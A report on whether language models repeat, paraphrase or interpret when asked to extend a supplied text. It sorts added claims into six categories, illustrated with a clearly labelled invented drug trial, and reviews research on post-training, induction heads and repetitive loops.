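# Whether language models interpret or only paraphrase when asked to extend a text

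## What counts as adding to a text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use these models, through products like ChatGPT and Claude, to write new text and to build on existing text, such as a draft that is too short, a set of results that needs discussion, or an argument they want developed further. In this report, the supplied text is the text a user gives the model, and the extension is what the model writes when asked to continue or expand it.

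An extension can simply restate the supplied text. It can also work out a consequence, explain a result, bring in facts from elsewhere, judge the evidence or make something up, and one fluent paragraph may do several of these. People often use language models to work on existing text. According to a Harvard summary of a study of ChatGPT use, with figures from 2025, writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those ask the model to edit, criticise or summarise text the user already has. The summary gives no separate figure for requests to extend a text, which differ from edits because an edit can succeed without adding anything.

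### How a model continues a text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, developers run a model over a very large collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjust it so that it gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, sets out the standard formula. For a text $X$ made of the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$,

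$$P(X) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the step, starting from the tokens of the supplied text. The same formula applies whether a token begins a repetition or a new thought.

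*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, includes a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has had only pre-training, completed from its opening. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. What the model added can't be false, because the story is fiction.

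In factual writing, a plausible continuation can be false. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's only objective is plausible continuation, so any correct answers it gives are a by-product. Their illustration is a textbook that prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may respond to a multiple-choice question with a wrong answer and a note on why it is wrong, which is a plausible continuation. They discuss tests of reasoning, but the same problem arises when a model extends a text. After a paragraph of trial results, a sentence giving percentages for side effects is highly plausible, whether or not the trial recorded any side effects.

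Strictly speaking, no one can ask a base model for anything, so the layout of the text has to indicate what should come next. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which simulates people in online discussions, gives its base models only a thread of posts, with no instruction. The prompt ends just after the next speaker's name, and the model continues from there.

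Post-training turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions and suits human preferences. Chan and colleagues describe two usual stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response, and score its predictions only on the response tokens. In preference tuning, each instruction comes with a preferred response and a rejected one, and training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them. *Once a Response, Always a Response* writes the result as the same product of token probabilities, with each token now also conditioned on the instruction. The assistant still predicts one token at a time, but the likely continuations are now those that look like a successful answer to a request. Marks and colleagues go further and treat the assistant as a character whose lines the model is completing, though they say they are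 unsure how complete this account is. On either description, a base model asked to continue a text treats it as the start of a document, whereas an assistant treats it as material that comes with a request. How much the assistant adds depends on what sort of response its training has favoured.

### What the request allows

Users phrase the request with verbs that mean different things. "Rewrite" means to put the same content in new words. "Continue" means to write whatever comes after the supplied text. "Comment on" means to make claims about the text, so a faithful paraphrase fails here, though it would fully satisfy "rewrite". "Expand" means to make the text longer, but it doesn't specify what to add.

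The prompts researchers use to produce rewritten or extended texts in bulk show how unsettled it is what counts as adding to a text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025), on detecting whether a model was trained on a copyrighted dataset, uses rephrasing prompts that forbid opinions and extra sentences, and continuation prompts that forbid repeating the beginning. The meanings of "rephrase" and "continue" are fairly clear, but researchers use "expand" to ask for nearly opposite things. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), a test of systems that convert texts into lists of numbers so that computers can compare their meanings, tells the model to add details, context and elaboration while keeping the core meaning. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a test of detectors for machine-written text, uses prompts in Chinese, French and German that ask for richer, more detailed content in the model's own style,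 also keeping the core meaning. But *DenMark* (2026), on hidden statistical marks in machine-written text, asks for a version 130 to 150% as long as the original and forbids "new facts, examples, numbers, named entities, or claims".

To follow the *DenMark* prompt exactly, a model would have to add three to five words for every ten without making a new claim. Even this prompt leaves room for new content, because it lets the model clarify implicit relationships, and stating a relationship that the original left implicit adds a claim. The prompts show what researchers wanted but not how well models complied. Still, they are more specific than anything an ordinary user is likely to type. If a user writes "expand this", making the same points at greater length is one of the things the request can mean.

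### Entailment and the six categories

Additions to a text have to be counted in claims, because length and wording are poor measures. A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself, and a sentence can contain several. Entailment is used to compare claims with the supplied text. Text A entails claim B if B must be true whenever A is true.

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, give a looser version for everyday language, in which A entails B when a person who reads and trusts A would infer that B is most likely true. They also give a logical version that makes room for what readers already know. Write $T$ for the supplied text, $K$ for the shared knowledge and $c$ for the claim. Then $T$ entails $c$ when

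$$T \wedge K \models c$$

that is, when $c$ is true in every case where $T$ and $K$ are both true. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", given the piece of shared knowledge that a painting is the work of whoever painted it. The reverse does not hold, since a person's works may be symphonies. When entailment holds in both directions, the two texts are paraphrases.

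When a sentence is cut or expanded, the longer version entails the shorter one, but not the reverse. *A Benchmark for Text Expansion* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which makes a separate task of inserting descriptive phrases into a sentence, requires the expanded sentence to entail the source. This protects the existing content but doesn't check what is added. One of the paper's model examples expands "my favorite sport is basketball" into a sentence that opens with "besides tennis" and ends by describing the speaker as a huge fan. The long sentence entails the short one, but the source doesn't mention tennis. Three annotators then judged whether the expansions in 2,000 of the English pairs were fluent and whether the inserted words cohered with the source, and they passed 90.95% of the pairs. They did not judge whether the insertions were true. Such additions may be harmless when someone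 wants livelier prose about basketball, but they would not be harmless in clinical results.

Most of what a model writes when it extends a text falls into six categories. A restatement is a claim already in the supplied text, whether copied or paraphrased. A derived consequence follows from the supplied text but does not appear in it. A background addition is general knowledge about the topic that does not depend on the supplied text. An interpretation is a supported claim about what the supplied material means, explains, implies or fails to show. An unsupported addition is a specific new claim that neither the supplied text nor reliable knowledge supports. Empty commentary sounds like analysis but makes no claim specific to the material.

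In the notation above, a claim is a derived consequence only if $T$ and $K$ together entail it and $K$ alone does not. Without the second condition, every well-known fact would count as a consequence of every text, because a claim that $K$ entails by itself still follows when one adds $T$. A claim that $K$ supports alone is a background addition, if $K$ includes reliable knowledge in general and not just common sense. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) gives an example. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model sometimes answers with Darwin's name and sometimes adds that he published the book in 1859. The long answer entails the short one, and the year is background. A standard entailment classifier gave 1,000 such pairs of correct answers a mean score of only 0.291 out of 1, averaged over both directions. The paper treats this as a fault because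 its purpose is to group answers that agree, but the low score is useful for counting additions, since the short answer doesn't entail the year.

An interpretation usually goes further than strict entailment allows. The text and shared knowledge make it reasonable to believe, but a careful opponent could still dispute it. It also depends on the text, which is what the claim is about. The most convenient test for empty commentary is to place the sentence after a different study and see whether it fits equally well. A background addition may also fit after another study on the same topic, but it makes a claim that somebody could check and find false. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between their informative expansion and a trivial one, in which the speaker is merely "sure that" basketball is the favourite sport, "as you know".

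### One trial, six continuations

The following supplied text is invented, and so is the drug.

> In a trial, 100 people took drug D and 100 took a placebo. Sixty people on drug D slept for over six hours, compared with 45 on the placebo. Researchers saw no effect in the 40 people over 65.

A model asked to continue it might write any of these sentences, also invented.

| Category | Continuation |
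|---|---|
| Restatement | More people slept for over six hours on drug D (60 of 100) than on placebo (45 of 100). |
| Derived consequence | The difference is 15 percentage points, or about 7 people treated for each extra person who slept over six hours. |
| Background addition | People tend to sleep less, and to wake more often, as they grow older. |
| Interpretation | With about 20 older people in each group, the trial cannot show that people over 65 do not benefit. |
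| Unsupported addition | Drug D failed in older people because the ageing liver clears it too quickly. |
| Empty commentary | These findings highlight the complex interplay between age and treatment response. |

The derived consequence follows by arithmetic: the difference is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and 1 divided by 0.15 is 6.7, the number of people treated per extra success. Anyone who accepts the counts has to accept this as a description of the trial. It is less reliable as a forecast for future patients, because the 95% interval around the difference, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 1 to about 29 percentage points. The number of people treated per extra success could therefore be as low as 4 or as high as 76. A sentence that limits the figure to "in this trial" states a derived consequence, but without those words it becomes an estimate about patients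 in general and needs the interval beside it.

The interpretation rests on the size of the subgroup. For two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

With rates near one half and 20 people per group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16, so a 95% interval extends roughly 30 points either side of the observed difference. Even if older people did equally well on drug D and placebo, the data would be compatible with anything from a 30-point benefit to a 30-point harm, a range that includes the 15-point benefit in the trial as a whole. By the same approximation, a comparison this small would miss a true 15-point benefit about five times in six. These figures assume that the 40 older people were split evenly, which the supplied text does not specify. A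 markedly uneven split would make the estimate less precise and so strengthen the conclusion.

The sentence about the liver, by contrast, has no support in the supplied text, which contains nothing about how the body handles drug D. Because the drug is invented, no outside pharmacology can fill the gap. The sentence also assumes that the drug failed in older people, which the data cannot establish. A hurried reader might still find it the most insightful of the six, since it is phrased as an explanation. Writing that the liver "may" clear the drug too quickly would weaken the claim to something true of almost any drug, which is close to empty commentary. The claim would be worth including only as an open hypothesis, preferably with a measurement that could test it.

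As for the complex interplay between age and treatment response, the sentence would sit just as happily under a trial of a blood-pressure tablet.

### Hard cases

A statement can add to a text that already entails it, just as a mathematician adds something by proving a theorem that follows from the axioms. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If lines *a*, *b* and *c* connect the corners of a triangle to the midpoints of the opposite sides, the point where *a* and *b* cross is also the point where *b* and *c* cross. A person can understand both descriptions without knowing that they refer to the same point. Entailment covers everything a text commits its reader to, regardless of how much work it takes to derive.

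Drug D offers a modest case of the same thing. Suppose the older people were split evenly between the two groups and showed exactly no difference. Then all 15 extra successes came from the 80 younger people in each group, and the difference among them was 15 in 80, or about 19 points. This follows strictly from the assumptions, and few readers would notice it unaided. But the text also entails that fewer than 61 people on drug D slept over six hours, that fewer than 62 did, and so on indefinitely. "Derived consequence" covers both theorems and trivial results like these. The number of such claims is therefore a poor measure of how useful an extension is, and a judge has to consider how long the derivation was and whether the reader wanted the result.

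The line between a restatement and a derived consequence is also unclear. The supplied text implies that "more than half of the people on drug D slept over six hours", but that sentence doesn't imply the supplied text, so it is not a strict paraphrase. It also adds nothing, since it only makes a number less precise. Wahle has a similar pair, "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick", which he accepts as roughly equivalent in many settings because "my" tells the listener which animal the speaker means. The same swap can change the meaning of other sentences, since a person who dislikes chihuahuas may be fond of dogs. The sensible rule is to count a claim as a restatement if it only drops part of a single statement or makes it less precise, and to keep "derived consequence" for claims that require a calculation or a combination of statements.

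A paraphrase can change a text's emphasis without changing its facts. "Forty of the 100 people on drug D slept six hours or less" is equivalent to "Sixty of the 100 people on drug D slept more than six hours", but it makes the drug sound much worse. Under the entailment test it is a restatement, which is the right result for counting claims, even though the new wording may steer the reader. Adding "only" before "sixty", however, suggests that the number falls short of some standard, and that judgement needs grounds.

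Near-copies that change the claim are more serious. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), a set of language tests for Turkish, instructs its annotators that a report of an alleged bankruptcy and a report of a confirmed one are not paraphrases, however alike the sentences look. Similarly, "Drug D has no effect in people over 65" is only a few words away from the supplied text, but it turns an observation in 40 people into a conclusion about all older people. It is an unsupported addition that looks like a restatement, which is probably among the easiest errors to miss in a careless extension. Rewording alone can introduce such changes. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) gives the example of rewording "I didn't go shopping today" as "I stayed home today", which is plausible and doesn't contradict the original but makes a different claim.

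The Turkish guidelines are more lenient about detail. They count two reports of an accident as paraphrases even if one says "in the morning" and the other "at eight in the morning", because either sentence could appear in a news story without changing its main claim. This works for testing whether two sentences tell the same story, but it is too lenient for counting additions, because eight o'clock is a new claim and could be wrong.

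A text can also use new wording without making a new claim. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025) had several models, including GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4, rebuild advertisements from shortened versions. When the advertisements had been shortened the most, 99 to 100% of the phrases in nearly all the models' versions were new, while similarity to the original advertisement stayed between 0.22 and 0.29. A reader judging by novelty of phrasing would have rated these versions very highly, even though they recovered little of the original's meaning.

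A summary can interpret a text through what it selects, even when it adds no claims. "Drug D increased the number of people who slept over six hours" is true of the trial and adds nothing, but it misleads a 70-year-old who reads only that sentence, because it omits the result for older patients. Choosing what to keep implies that the rest can be left out without loss, and checking the sentences one at a time won't reveal that implied claim. An extension is less misleading in this way because the supplied text still appears above it. But an extension that spends three paragraphs on the headline result and never mentions the older patients still implies a judgment about which result matters. An assessment therefore has to consider selection across the whole extension as well as count the claims.

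The point about 40 older people is a commonplace to a statistician but may be news to a patient, because they bring different background knowledge, $K$ in the notation above. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis concede that it can be unclear which knowledge belongs in $K$. If it includes a first course in statistics, the width of the interval follows by calculation, so that part of the interpretation becomes a derived consequence. The step from the interval to the verdict is still interpretive, because it requires accepting that 95% is a suitable standard, that a 15-point benefit would be worth having, and that "no effect was seen" means a difference near zero. Two people who want to sort the same extension in the same way should agree beforehand on whose knowledge $K$ is, for instance that of a competent reader in the field. The categories describe only how a claim relates to the supplied text,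 so a claim that counts as new may already be well known elsewhere.

### Knowledge telling and knowledge transforming

The six categories sort finished claims without considering how the writer arrived at them. Psychologists of writing studied that question long before language models existed. Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of composing, which *Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988) describes in detail and tests.

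In knowledge telling, the writer uses cues from the assignment and genre to search memory, checks that what comes up is appropriate, and writes it down. The new sentence then supplies cues for the next search. The result can be sensible and well formed without the writer having to solve problems about the point of the piece, because the writer's memory is already organised and the genre provides a shape. Knowledge transforming involves work in two problem spaces. In the content space, the writer works out what is true and consistent, and in the rhetorical space, what the text should achieve. Problems pass back and forth between the two. For instance, a writer who wants to strengthen an argument looks for an example, cannot find a good one, revises the belief, and then has to change the argument. Bereiter and colleagues suggest that this is why experienced writers report being surprised by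 what they have written.

To test the idea, they asked 36 schoolchildren in Grades 4, 6 and 8 and six adults to think aloud while planning an essay on whether children should be able to choose the subjects they study. Raters scored the main point of each plan at one of three levels. At level 1, the plan had no clear point or only answered the question ("No, I don't think students should choose"). At level 2, the writer extended or qualified the topic, for example by saying that high-school pupils should choose but younger ones should not. At level 3, the writer had a distinct idea that could organise an essay, such as that the degree of choice should increase with age. The raters also looked for six kinds of planning move, such as searching for a main point or checking whether all the ideas fit together. Older writers reached more sophisticated points and took longer over them, and the planning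 moves could account for the sophistication. The study is small, and its six adults were all volunteers from one university education course, but the three-level scale is useful.

The scale adds to the categories by rating the piece as a whole. A text with one interpretation buried among twenty restatements may have similar counts of claims to a text built around that interpretation, even though they are very different pieces of writing. An extension of the drug D text would be at level 1 if its main point were that the drug improved sleep, and at level 2 if it said that the drug improved sleep overall but showed no effect in older people. At level 3, it might argue that the trial answers the question for adults in general but leaves it open for older people, and organize everything else around that argument.

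Knowledge telling also explains a kind of extension that scores misleadingly well when additions are counted. Someone who knows a lot about sleep can write pages about ageing, insomnia and sedatives, all true and on topic, without discussing the trial. The writer retrieves these background additions by topic. To interpret the trial, the writer has to apply general knowledge to its particular figures.

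A text is weak evidence of how it was produced, though. Bereiter and colleagues make this point about level 2, where the writer may have worked out the qualification during planning or may already have had it in memory. The problem is worse with a language model. Knowledge telling, with its cues from the topic and from the text so far, closely resembles next-token prediction, but the resemblance doesn't show that a model can do nothing else. Nor can we infer from a correct interpretation that the model did more than knowledge telling. Warnings about small subgroups are a convention of the discussion sections of medical papers, so a model could produce the right interpretation of drug D from the genre alone. The interpretation would be correct and useful to the reader either way, but it wouldn't be evidence of how the model produced it.

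Researchers have so far applied the distinction mainly to the people who use the models. *AI in the Writing Process* (2025) describes exercises in which students write from given sources as a good way to develop and assess knowledge transforming, and a request to extend a supplied text closely resembles such an exercise. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues from the theory that students lose little when they hand over grammar and the organisation of ideas they already understand, but much more when they hand over the arguments and the synthesis of sources. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI*, Cheng, Lyons and colleagues (2024) analysed records of 1,445 sessions in which 60 people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3, a model from 2020. They treated accepting a suggestion unchanged as a sign of knowledge telling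 and reworking it as a sign of knowledge transforming. Under that coding, unchanged acceptance counts as telling even when the suggestion contains a sharp and well-grounded interpretation.

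## Why models repeat the text they are given

Writers reuse their words to say new things, and a model that has learned to predict writers should do the same. A paragraph that follows the drug D results, for example, will very probably contain the words "placebo" and "slept", because documents tend to stay on their topic, but it needn't repeat the claim that 60 people slept for over six hours. One common explanation of restatement overlooks this difference. It is that a model writes text that is likely to follow its context, text that resembles the context is likely to follow it, and so a model asked to extend a text will mostly say the same things again. The first step is roughly right, but the second confuses using the same words as the context with repeating its claims.

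### What next-word prediction implies

Taken strictly, next-word prediction might even lead away from restatement. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) examine an argument to this effect in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* It rests on an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers try to tell their listeners something useful without saying more than they need to. Someone who has said "I have two cats" may well add "One is orange" but is unlikely to add "I have a cat". In the formal version, a speaker who has said $x$ goes on to say $y$ with probability

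$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(i(y \mid x, w) - c(y)\big)$$

Here $i$ is the information that $y$ gives a listener who has heard $x$ and holds the beliefs $w$, and $c$ is the effort of saying $y$, which grows with its length. A restatement takes effort but gives no information, so it is the least likely of the sentences that take equal effort and don't contradict $x$. A perfect model of such speakers would therefore almost never restate $x$.

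Real writers repeat themselves more often than a perfectly economical speaker would. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news and other web text, and used two classifiers and then a manual check to find cases where the first five sentences entail the sixth. This was true of 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia, 0.27% in books and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, the highest rate among six sources. A perfectly economical speaker would write such a sentence at most about once in 20,000. The percentages are minimums, since both classifiers had to agree, and they leave out sentences that repeat something from further back. But even if the true rates were ten times higher, about four in five sentences in the news collection would still say something that the previous five did not entail.

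Merrill and colleagues tested older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 and its chat version, on standard sets of sentence pairs. Contrary to the theory, the models tended to assign the second sentence a higher probability if the first entailed it. The pattern held when the researchers left out contradictory pairs, but it reversed in a test of sentences built around "and" and "or". Their tentative explanation is that people repeat themselves on purpose in some contexts, such as when explaining something, and that the models have learned this.

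This result gives the argument for restatement less support than it first seems to, because the test compares individual sentences, and a text has far more possible new continuations than restatements. Suppose, for illustration, that one restatement is 20 times as likely as each of 2,000 plausible new sentences. The chance of getting the restatement is then 20 in 2,020, or about 1%.

That changes if the software running the model favours likely tokens. Most systems have a setting called temperature, $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged. At $T = 0.5$ the weight of the restatement rises from 20 to 400 while each new sentence keeps a weight of 1, so the chance of restatement rises to 17%. At $T = 0.25$ it is 99%. This is only an illustration, because temperature applies to one token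 at a time, but it shows how a model can give new content nearly all of the probability at $T = 1$ and still produce a restatement at a lower temperature.

Whether a model restates the text also depends on the kind of document. If the supplied text looks like the end of an article, a summary is a likely next paragraph. If it is the abstract of a scientific paper, the usual continuation is an introduction that repeats some of its content. The training objective should therefore lead models to restate the text in some places and add new content in most others, so a general tendency to restate would need another cause.

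### Base and post-trained models on the same opening

Post-training is the most obvious possible cause of this repetition. One could test this by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same human-written opening and counting the new claims in each continuation. Several studies use similar designs, but they count something other than new claims.

The closest match to an ordinary request to extend a text comes from *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of English and Czech texts written by models. The base models received only the first part of a human text, while the instruction-tuned models were also asked to "continue the text in the same manner and style" for at least five thousand words. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses this method to compare models with human writers, and finds that the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human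 style best overall. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed little from the base version in informative genres, but its fiction moved further towards the stylistic extreme of that genre. These results concern only style, and even a text that matches its source's style perfectly can repeat the source or make things up.

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Llama and Gemma models, half of them base models, take over one speaker's part in dialogues from three English collections. They compared each reply with what the human had said at the same point. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the human did. In radio interviews, however, models often reused less than the humans. Base models generally reused more than instruction-tuned ones.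 Blevins and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning encourages models to introduce new information, though they did not test this. Length may explain part of the difference between base and instruction-tuned models, because the study measured the share of a reply's words that also occur in the previous turn, and a longer reply has more room for other words.

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalyzed one of the three collections, using software to compare the meaning of each reply with that of the previous turn. All 16 models stayed closer in meaning to the previous turn than the human speakers did. In all eight pairs, the instruction-tuned model stayed closer than its base version, even though the pairs split evenly on closeness in wording. As Eberstadt acknowledges, the measure can't separate a paraphrase from a new remark on the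 same topic, so these results don't establish that post-training replaces copying with paraphrase. Another reason for caution is that instruction-tuned models shared more grammatical patterns with the previous turn than base models did, but fewer once the analysis held constant how much grammatical structure each reply contained. The replies were also limited to 40 tokens, and answering another speaker is a different task from extending that speaker's text.

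In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) studied how the predictability of a model's output varies with its length. They generated 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts in each of four tasks, including story writing and sentence completion, using base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each prompt they calculated the correlation between an output's length and its average uncertainty per token. A negative correlation means that longer outputs are more predictable, as they would be if the model filled the space with repetition. The correlation was negative for the base models in most cases, and instruction tuning raised it in 11 of 12 comparisons. In story writing, it rose from −0.27 to 0.16 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.24 to −0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B. This counts against the idea that post-trained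 models write at length by repeating themselves. It doesn't show that they add anything of value, because invented details, such as a made-up percentage, are also unpredictable.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* reports that base models gave more varied replies to the same Reddit thread than post-trained models did. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a similar difference for stories that all began with the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. But variety between attempts doesn't show that any one of them is novel. Ten extensions that each invented a different side effect would score as more varied than ten that all made the same sharp point about the 40 older people.

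These results leave open how post-training affects restatement. The base models borrowed more words and became more predictable in longer outputs, while the post-trained models stayed closer to the meaning of the text they were answering, and none of the studies counted the claims.

### Two ways of copying

Language models contain components that copy text, whatever their training. Most current models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a kind of attention head, called an induction head, that continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

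An induction head copies text in two steps. Suppose the supplied text contains "drug D" and the model has just written "drug" again. In an early layer, another head has marked each token with the token before it, so "D" is marked as following "drug". In a later layer, the induction head attends to the token marked as following "drug", which is "D", and raises the probability that "D" comes next. In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, a new A makes B more likely, even if A and B are random tokens that never occurred together in training. Repeating this process copies whole passages. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely, then "on", then "the".

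Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most of a model's ability to use its context. In small models, switching the heads off weakened this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off induction heads while models learned to predict artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. One with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance, and switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

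Induction heads make repetition more likely, but other parts of the network can outweigh them. Good extensions need them too. Without some way of copying, a model couldn't keep using the drug's name or correctly repeat the figure of 40 older people, and an interpretation needs accurate figures to be useful.

But copying single tokens doesn't account for paraphrase. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads, which they called concept induction heads, that copy whole words by meaning. They tested four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find these heads, they used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They recorded a head's output when the model was about to repeat the word, then inserted that output into a run where the word had not appeared earlier. If this raised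 the probability of the second token, "ax", the head was probably carrying the whole word. To find the token-level heads, they used random tokens and looked at the very next token.

The concept heads and token heads overlap little, and disabling them has different effects. Without the top concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy. Without the top token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and copy ordinary English words, since either group of heads is enough to copy those. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but less clear for Pythia-6.9B.

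The most direct evidence on restatement comes from copying whole sentences. Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads in Llama-2-7B and had it copy a literary sentence about a commentator rereading his notes. The model paraphrased the sentence. It dropped "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times" and altered the word order, but kept the gist. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the models paraphrased. The researchers disabled 32 heads because that number brought out the effect without stopping the copying altogether. The models were also set up to copy, so the result doesn't show what they would do if asked to extend a text.

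Even so, it suggests that paraphrase is weaker evidence of interpretation than readers tend to assume. Readers often take new wording as a sign that a writer has understood the material, but these models paraphrased because they were still copying the meaning after exact copying had become difficult. An instruction such as "use your own words" could also move a model from exact copying to paraphrase, since the model can follow it by keeping the meanings and changing the tokens.

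In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied an older kind of summariser with an explicit switch between writing and copying. For each word of a summary, the system blended two sets of probabilities, one over its whole vocabulary (writing) and one over the words of the source (copying), with weights that added up to 1. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the weight on writing averaged 0.20, so the system mostly copied. Over a fifth of the total weight on writing went to the punctuation at the ends of sentences. When Wilber and colleagues forced the system to write more, it produced simple substitutions and factual errors but added nothing of substance. The system was tiny by today's standards and its task was to shorten texts, so the results are limited evidence of what current models can do.

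### How repetition feeds itself

A model's own output becomes part of its context, so it can copy anything it has already repeated. Once a sentence has appeared twice, the context contains two places where its opening words lead to the same ending. Induction heads should then make a third appearance even more likely.

In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to continue. In one run at temperature 0.5, it began to repeat a sentence about "the aestheticization of art" word for word after about 50 tokens. In other runs, the repetition was less obvious. One continuation discussed the "historicity", "existentiality" and "temporality" of *Dasein*, Heidegger's term for human existence, and said each time that the feature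 was not just one thing but a fundamental aspect of Dasein's being. Because each sentence names a different feature, a test for repeated sentences could miss the problem, even though the text hardly develops.

To detect both kinds of failure, Du and Tanaka-Ishii treated the model's probabilities for the next token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the text grows, the points trace a path. Let $C(\varepsilon)$ be the share of pairs of points that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Over a suitable range,

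$$C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{d}$$

and the exponent $d$, the correlation dimension, indicates in how many independent directions the path still moves. A path that keeps returning to the same few places has a low $d$. The researchers counted a continuation as collapsed if $d$ was not above 8.

At temperature 0.7, only 8% of the 1,000-token continuations avoided collapse. Collapse was less common at higher temperatures but more common in longer continuations. Over 4,000 tokens, 6% avoided collapse at temperature 1.0 and 55% at 1.2. When the researchers adjusted the temperature throughout to keep uncertainty about the next token at a fixed, fairly high level, exact loops became less common, but the text still fell into templates and kept returning to the same ideas.

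Du and Tanaka-Ishii trace the failure to a few persistent directions in the model's stored record of earlier tokens. They illustrate this with a toy system in which the average of all past positions biases the next step. Below a critical temperature, a small early lean to one side becomes permanent. Weakening the persistent directions in the real model raised the share of outputs that avoided collapse from 8% to 56% at temperature 0.7, and from 6% to 99% over 4,000 tokens at temperature 1.0.

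They also had two language models judge the 1,000-token continuations that had not collapsed, partly on how much new content each one added to the article. On a 10-point scale where 3 meant minimal advancement, GPT-5-mini's scores for new content averaged 2.5 without the intervention and 2.2 with it. DeepSeek-R1-14B's scores for the same texts averaged 7.2 and 7.1. The judges' averages differed by nearly five points, so neither is a reliable measure of how much the continuations added. But neither judge's scores changed significantly with the intervention, which suggests that preventing repetition doesn't by itself lead a model to add more new content.

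The instruction-tuned models in the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were slightly less prone to collapse than the base model. This fits the findings on predictability and is another reason to doubt that post-training causes loops. But all three models are small, so their collapse rates aren't a reliable guide to those of the much larger models behind today's main assistants.

### The pressure of length

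The request itself can force a model to repeat. Suppose a user's notes contain 8 claims in 120 words, or 15 words per claim, and the user asks for 600 words. The other 480 words leave room for

$$\frac{600 - 120}{15} = 32$$

more claims at the same density. They have to come from somewhere. The model can repeat the 8 claims, bring in background, reason from the notes to consequences and interpretations, or invent. It can also write fewer claims and surround them with empty commentary. These numbers are invented, but any extension has to solve the same sum.

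Most users would presumably prefer new claims to come from reasoning about the notes, but the notes support only a limited number. Suppose they support ten consequences and interpretations worth having. That leaves 22 claims to fill. If the user asks for 1,000 words instead, there is room for about 59 new claims, and the gap grows to 49. At this density, the five-thousand-word minimum in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* would require over 300 additional claims. An able model with good background knowledge can write more before it starts padding, but it can't draw more from the notes than they support. Training for faithfulness discourages claims that the source doesn't support, which rules out some of the remaining options and may make repetition the safest way to reach the target length.

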